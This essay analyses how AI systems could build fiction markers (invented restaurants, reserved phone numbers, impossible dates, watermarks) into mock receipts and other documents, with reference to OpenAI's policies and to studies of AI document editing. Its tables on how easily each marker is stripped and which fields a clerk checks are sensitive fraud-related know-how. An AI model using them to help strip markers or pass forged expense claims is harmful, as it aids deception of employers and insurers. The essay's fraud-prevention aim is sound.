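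Using both kinds of marker protects against different failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that seven in ten clerks notice a silly restaurant name and that software catches nine in ten reserved numbers. If the two failures are independent, only 3 per cent of the mock receipts will get past both. If the company approves small claims without a clerk, 10 per cent of the mock receipts for those claims will get through, because no person reads the restaurant's name. The same reasoning applies to any office where a person and a program both read the claim.

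A system that relies on forensic markers should also tell the user which details it invented, so that at least one person can point to them as evidence that the document is fictional if it reaches people it wasn't meant for.

### OpenAI's rules on forged and sample documents

OpenAI publishes two sets of rules that are relevant to mock documents. One covers how its models should behave, and the other covers what customers may do with those models.

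OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster. The model should refuse but offer to explain how to appeal or find a patient advocate, and refusing without such an offer counts as a violation. This case is easy because the user admits to a dishonest purpose. It does not settle what the model should do for a film-maker who wants a signed prescription.

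In another example, a user writing a satirical news article asks for made-up government statistics. The model should comply, and in the sample answer "the Ministry of Finance" announces that unemployment has fallen to 2.3 per cent. OpenAI explains that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". But the rule this example illustrates also forbids misleading third parties, and someone who saw the statistic without the article could reasonably expect it to be true. Attributing the statistic to "the Ministry of Good News" would have protected that reader and been funnier.

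When a request is ambiguous, the model should assume good intentions. It should never ask users to explain their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It may ask questions that would improve the answer, or make a reasonable assumption and say so. Built-in markers fit these rules well because a model can put The Imaginary Spoon on a receipt and mention that the restaurant is invented, without asking why the user wants the receipt.

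OpenAI acknowledges that some misuse, including scams, is hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the content afterwards. The company deals with such misuse mainly in other ways, such as acting against accounts. That does not help when an honest user requests the document and somebody else misuses it, because there is no dishonest account to close. A marker in the document is one of the few measures that could still work.

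OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November 2026, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They don't name any types of document, so the same picture of a steakhouse receipt can be acceptable in a lesson but a violation in an expense claim. Users who break the rules may lose access.

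The policies also require OpenAI's review and approval for law enforcement uses, and allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners. Case-by-case approval could suit a border agency that needs realistic passports for training, because OpenAI could set conditions on who handles them. A small film company would probably find it easier to change its prop passport than to seek approval.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Spec on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The summaries mention subjects such as teenagers and false premises, but not forged or sample documents. They also refer to small changes without listing them.

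Published rules do not show what a model will do, and OpenAI wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Axios test of April 2025, in which ChatGPT made an employment document but refused a driving licence, is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A useful new test would request each document in the ranking three times, once with no stated purpose, once for a lesson, and once to support a false claim. It would record whether the model refused and whether it invented the issuer or used a real one.

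The Spec also contains a ready-made way to decide how firmly a system should insist on a marker. Its "root" rules apply whatever the user asks. A "user" default gives way to an explicit instruction, and a "guideline" gives way to context alone. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI does not apply these levels to markers, but they match the ranking fairly well:

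- On identity papers and banknotes, the changed format would be a root rule, so a user could not talk the system out of it.
- On receipts and payslips, the invented issuer would be a user default. A film-maker could ask for a real restaurant, and the system could then add a reserved telephone number.
- In diaries and menus, any marker would be a guideline, and a request for realistic fiction would be enough to remove it.

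### The objection from honest users

Conspicuous markers can spoil fiction. If a novelist is writing about a woman who forges a prescription for her dying husband, a drug called Exampletol would make the scene comic. Teachers and writers may also feel accused of planning a fraud if an AI system puts a name like Exampleton into every letter, although nearly all of them want the document for the reason they give.

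The complaint about tone is easier to address. The CFPB's official sample mortgage form uses the name Ficus Bank, and its readers have no reason to feel accused. An AI system can likewise treat an invented name as a normal feature of a sample. It can say "I've used an invented restaurant, and you can change the name," which describes the receipt, rather than "I can't use a real restaurant because of fraud," which casts suspicion on the user. The system should also remember the choice, so that a novelist who needs 30 letters does not have to discuss it for each one.

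The damage to the story is harder to avoid, but the marker can often go where someone relying on the document will look and the audience will not. A film audience sees the prescription for two seconds and notices the husband's name and the shaking handwriting. A pharmacist needs the drug, the dose and the prescriber's details. The prop can therefore have a believable name and handwriting, but an invented drug that sounds real and a telephone number reserved for drama. The scene loses nothing, and the pharmacist cannot fill the prescription as written. The prop maker has to check that the drug's name is not on a list of real medicines.

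This solution does not work for a newspaper article in a serious novel, because the novel's audience and anyone who later mistakes the article for news will read the same words. But an invented place does not have to sound silly. George Eliot set *Middlemarch* in a town that does not exist, and readers do not usually complain that this makes the book less believable. A news report from such a town would suit the novel. If the report were read outside the novel, the town's name would not warn a casual reader as "Exampleton" might, but anyone who looked for the town on a map would discover that it was invented.

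## How easily each marker is removed, and what it costs

An invented town does little harm to a serious novel, but a dishonest reader can replace the town's name with a real one. A marker's value therefore depends on how hard it is to remove, as well as on who would notice it. The table compares eight kinds of marker. Its entries are judgements based on the cases so far, since no experiment seems to have compared these markers directly.

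| Marking | What stripping would involve | Who would notice it if it stayed | Cost to the honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachable disclaimer | Removing one part and leaving the rest alone | Anyone who sees that part | Almost none |
| Words printed across the document | Restoring whatever is under the words | Most readers if the words are large, few if they are small | Hides some of the content and shows on camera |
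| Altered size | Making a new copy at the normal size | People who handle the paper, but not people who see only an image | Looks wrong in an actor's hand |
| Invented place | Replacing the name wherever it appears, and any details that depend on it | Almost anyone if the name is absurd, otherwise people who know the area or look it up | None in most lessons, but an absurd name can ruin a serious scene |
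| Impossible date | Changing a digit or two | Careful readers, and software that accepts only real dates | Confuses exercises that depend on the time between events |
| Reserved number | Replacing one number | Anyone who rings it or checks the published list | Almost none, though many viewers recognise 555 |
| Statistical watermark | Changing much of the wording or the image | Software with the right detector | Almost none |
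| Provenance metadata | Very little, since ordinary copying can lose it by accident | Software that reads the record | None |

Some of the markings that inconvenience honest users least are also the easiest to remove. Buyers of novelty identity cards could throw away the pouch that carried the disclaimer, and a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata. How easily printed words can be hidden depends on their size and position, and on some prop banknotes an imitation signature was enough to cover them. For a receipt, an invented place best balances convenience and resistance to removal, because it doesn't inconvenience the teacher and removing it means changing several lines.

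A newer kind of watermark could reveal that someone has removed a marker. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a pattern hidden in an image that lets software outline any part that has been changed. The researchers tested it on 100 of the documents in which Wu and colleagues had altered numbers, adding the watermark to the genuine page before inserting the false field. They measured accuracy with F1, which reaches 1 only if the software outlines every altered pixel and nothing else. The score was 0.955 on clean copies, even though the altered fields typically covered less than 1 per cent of the page. After JPEG compression, which is commonly used to shrink photograph files, it fell to 0.319 at the lightest setting and 0.139 at the heaviest. An employer with the original file could probably see that someone had replaced "The Imaginary Spoon", but an employer with a compressed copy might not.

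### Counting the edits on the teacher's receipt

Suppose the teacher's receipt has five built-in markers. The restaurant is The Imaginary Spoon, the town is Exampleton, the telephone number is reserved for drama, the date is 30 February, and "Lesson 4" appears where the receipt number should be. Suppose a second receipt, also for $22.00, names a believable restaurant, and its only marker is the word "sample" in the footer. The table shows how many fields a pupil's relative would have to change on each receipt before an employer paid it.

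| What the employer does | "Sample" footer | Five built-in markers |
|---|---|---|
| Pays small claims without reading the receipt | 0 | 0 |
| Has a clerk read the receipt carefully | 1 | 4 |
| Also compares the telephone number with the reserved list | 1 | 5 |
| Also looks for a matching card payment | Editing is not enough | Editing is not enough |

A careful clerk would see the restaurant, the town, the date and the lesson number, but would have no reason to look up the telephone number. A hurried clerk might miss some of these, so a reader without software will probably require no more than four. This estimate is based on how each check works, and there seems to be no study of which fields employers insist on.

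The lesson number is mainly a marker for people. In *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a test of AI systems that read receipts, the invoice number and item details were the hardest fields for the systems. A program that has trouble reading receipt numbers may not detect that "Lesson 4" isn't a receipt number.

The relative only has to delete the footer from one receipt, but has to replace each built-in marker in the other with something believable. The replacements must also be consistent with each other, since the restaurant has to be in the town and the employee has to have been there on that date.

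The teacher can increase the number of edits needed by making the details depend on one another. Suppose the 10 per cent service charge becomes "Exampleton meal tax, 10%". The food and drink still cost $20.00, the tax is $2.00 and the total is still $22.00. Anyone who moves the restaurant to a real town must now also change the name of the tax, its rate, the amount and the total. If the real town charged 6 per cent, the tax would be $1.20 and the total $21.20. This raises the number of edits from five to nine, but the receipt is no longer than before and the pupils have the same sum to check.

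Repeating a marker is less effective than adding a dependent detail. If "The Imaginary Spoon" also appears in a thank-you line at the bottom, the relative only has to make the same edit again. To correct a dependent detail, such as the tax rate, the relative has to notice that it is now wrong and work out what it should be. If the relative overlooks it, the receipt contains a contradiction that an expenses program with a table of local tax rates could find.

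More edits also mean more chances of a mistake. If each edit had a 95 per cent chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, all five would be right 77 per cent of the time and all nine 63 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because a patient person can check the result and try again.

### How well AI systems edit documents

The number of fields matters less if an AI system can change all of them at once. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well AI systems remove signs of fiction from mock documents. Several from those years measured related kinds of editing, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as success.

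The closest experiment is the one on loans by Ren and colleagues, in which AI agents had to make three edited versions of each of 47 documents. Of these 141 files, 134 (95 per cent) passed the researchers' checks. But only 31 of the 132 files that reviewers then judged had no contradictions in their identifying numbers. The agents could usually change the details in a single file, but did not keep them consistent across a whole loan application.

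This partly supports the idea of linking markers together. The reviewers missed most of the contradictions and raised no justified concern about any of the 31 consistent files. The figures also don't show how consistent a more careful editor could have made the files.

Some traces of the original were in places where readers seldom look. The edited payslips still had the real owner's name in the PDF's bookmarks, and no reviewer mentioned it. *WordEval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit Word documents, warns that screenshots and checks of the visible text can miss editing failures. An investigator with the digital file might find such traces, but an expenses clerk with a printout could not.

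Editing a picture of a document is harder, because the system has to draw the new letters and leave everything else unchanged. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 versions of image-editing models and used another AI model to grade the results out of 5. On edits that mainly involved text, the best model, Seedream-5.0-Pro, averaged 4.291. But on 280 tasks with requirements for both the text and the rest of the image, it met every requirement only 27.1 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 did so 25.0 per cent.

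These rates probably understate how well the models would do on a receipt, because the instructions for text edits averaged about 125 tokens, far more than someone needs to ask for a different town. But the results also show that a model can have a high average score and still leave many edits incomplete. This matters when a receipt has nine details to change and one leftover "Exampleton" would reveal that it is fictional.

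*VDE Bench* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers edits to crowded pages such as research papers and financial reports. Leading AI models produced 6,499 edited pages, some by changing the image and others by changing the code behind the page. Human reviewers accepted 3,506 of them, or 54 per cent. They accepted only pages that earned full marks for following the instruction, looking authentic and being satisfactory overall, so some rejected pages might still have satisfied a casual reader.

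Yi and colleagues then gave the accepted tasks to seven open models, which anyone can download. In the edited area, the best model's text had an average similarity of 0.829 to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. The models placed text more accurately when changing existing words than when adding new ones, with an average overlap with the correct position of 0.778 for changes and 0.535 for additions. This is slight evidence for leaving out a whole element, such as a seal, instead of replacing it with an obviously false one. None of the pages was a till receipt, which has far less text to disturb.

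*TextEditBench* (Gui, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing dependent details in images. Some of its tasks required a model to work out the consequences of a change, such as the new date when an event moves by four days. The best average scores for this were 2.57 out of 5 on images made with design software and 2.73 on real ones, compared with best scores of 3.44 and 3.96 for getting the text itself right. An AI model did the grading here too, and newer image editors have appeared since.

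*WeEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that leading models often produced blurred or invented characters in complicated text edits, especially in scripts such as Arabic and Thai. *TextSculptor* (2026) found that models tend to trade off text accuracy against visual quality and an unchanged background. A successful edit can be hard to detect, because AI editing may not leave the sharp edges that older forgery detectors rely on, as Fu and colleagues point out.

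Editing plain text raises none of these problems with lettering or background. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) warns that language models introduce errors into documents they are given to edit, but it deals with long pieces of work, and a receipt is short. There seems to be no published success rate for changing a few names and dates in a short text. The rate is probably close to 100 per cent, so a built-in marker in plain text relies on readers noticing it before anyone tries to remove it.

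### The forger's cheapest route

Someone who wants a false receipt can strip a mock one or make a new one with another tool. A sensible forger will choose whichever costs less:

cost to the forger = the smaller of S and F

S is the effort needed to strip the markers from a mock document, and F is the effort needed to make a forgery from scratch. Markers raise S but not F. Once S is higher than F, the forger ignores the mock document, and further markers make no difference.

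Suppose, with invented figures, that the five markers on the teacher's receipt take ten minutes to strip. When forging a receipt from scratch took an hour, a forger would have stripped the teacher's receipt instead, so the markers added ten minutes of work. If another tool makes a convincing receipt in one minute, the forger will use that tool. Linking the markers so that stripping takes 20 minutes would then add nothing to the forger's work.

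Cheap alternatives already exist for receipts, as Wu and colleagues could alter a field in a genuine one for about a cent. The synthetic photographs in *Can You Trust What You See* also took little effort. GPT-4o described each real photograph, and each image model made one picture from the description. Participants still recognised only about half of the pictures from the two most convincing models as synthetic.

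Identity papers are a partial exception. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, finds that general AI tools can increasingly do what once required specialist skill, but that flaws remain, such as inconsistent fonts and badly restored backgrounds. Vinogradov likewise found that image models could not reproduce an identity document's forensic features. A forgery that would pass a close examination is therefore still hard to make. This doesn't make markers more useful, however, because an AI-made mock passport would lack those forensic features even with its markers removed.

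The objection therefore holds for determined forgers, and an AI company should not present built-in markers as a serious obstacle to them. But it applies only to people who have already decided to commit fraud and are comparing ways to do it.

Many mock documents cause trouble without anyone making that comparison. A classroom receipt can end up in an envelope of real ones, or a page of a court exercise can turn up without its cover. The Kings County residents who found the wolf letter in their mailboxes were not considering forgery, and neither were the shoppers who copied a number from a sample card in a new wallet. S and F are irrelevant in such cases because nobody is trying to strip the document, and a marker that the reader notices can prevent the mistake.

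Casual misuse also works differently from planned fraud. A relative who finds a believable receipt on the kitchen table may be tempted to add it to an expense claim, but might do nothing if they had to replace its markers with an invented restaurant, date and tax rate for $22.00. Someone who has changed nine details can also hardly claim to have picked up the wrong receipt by mistake. No one seems to have measured how many people a marker would deter. An experiment could estimate this by offering volunteers a small payment for receipts and leaving marked and unmarked mock receipts within reach.

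Markers also change what the AI system supplies. Suppose a user falsely says that a receipt is for a lesson. If the system fills in a real restaurant and a plausible date, it has made a finished forgery. If it instead uses The Imaginary Spoon and 30 February, a class can still use the receipt, but the user has to replace those details to deceive anyone. That may take only a minute with another tool, but the system's maker is not supplying finished forgeries to everyone who claims to need them for a class.

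The objection also depends on another tool being available, and every company can say this about its competitors. If they all decide that markers are pointless because forgeries are easy to make elsewhere, that decision will help keep them easy to make. If the most popular systems used invented details by default, F would rise, at least for people who don't know where else to look.

It might not rise for long, because companies cannot withdraw open models that people have already downloaded. The best open model tested by He and colleagues scored 3.882 on text edits, not far below the leader's 4.291. Extra training also raised the score of another open model, FLUX.2 [dev], from 1.083 to 3.517 on five kinds of general image edit that the researchers chose as weak points.

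If markers mainly prevent accidents and casual misuse, they cannot justify much inconvenience to honest users. The markers on the teacher's receipt cause very little, and the lesson number may even help with filing. Markers are much more inconvenient for a law teacher who has to cover a real state's rules, or a novelist whose serious scene they would make comic. Stopping criminals is a poor reason to insist on a marker in those cases, because a determined criminal would use another tool.
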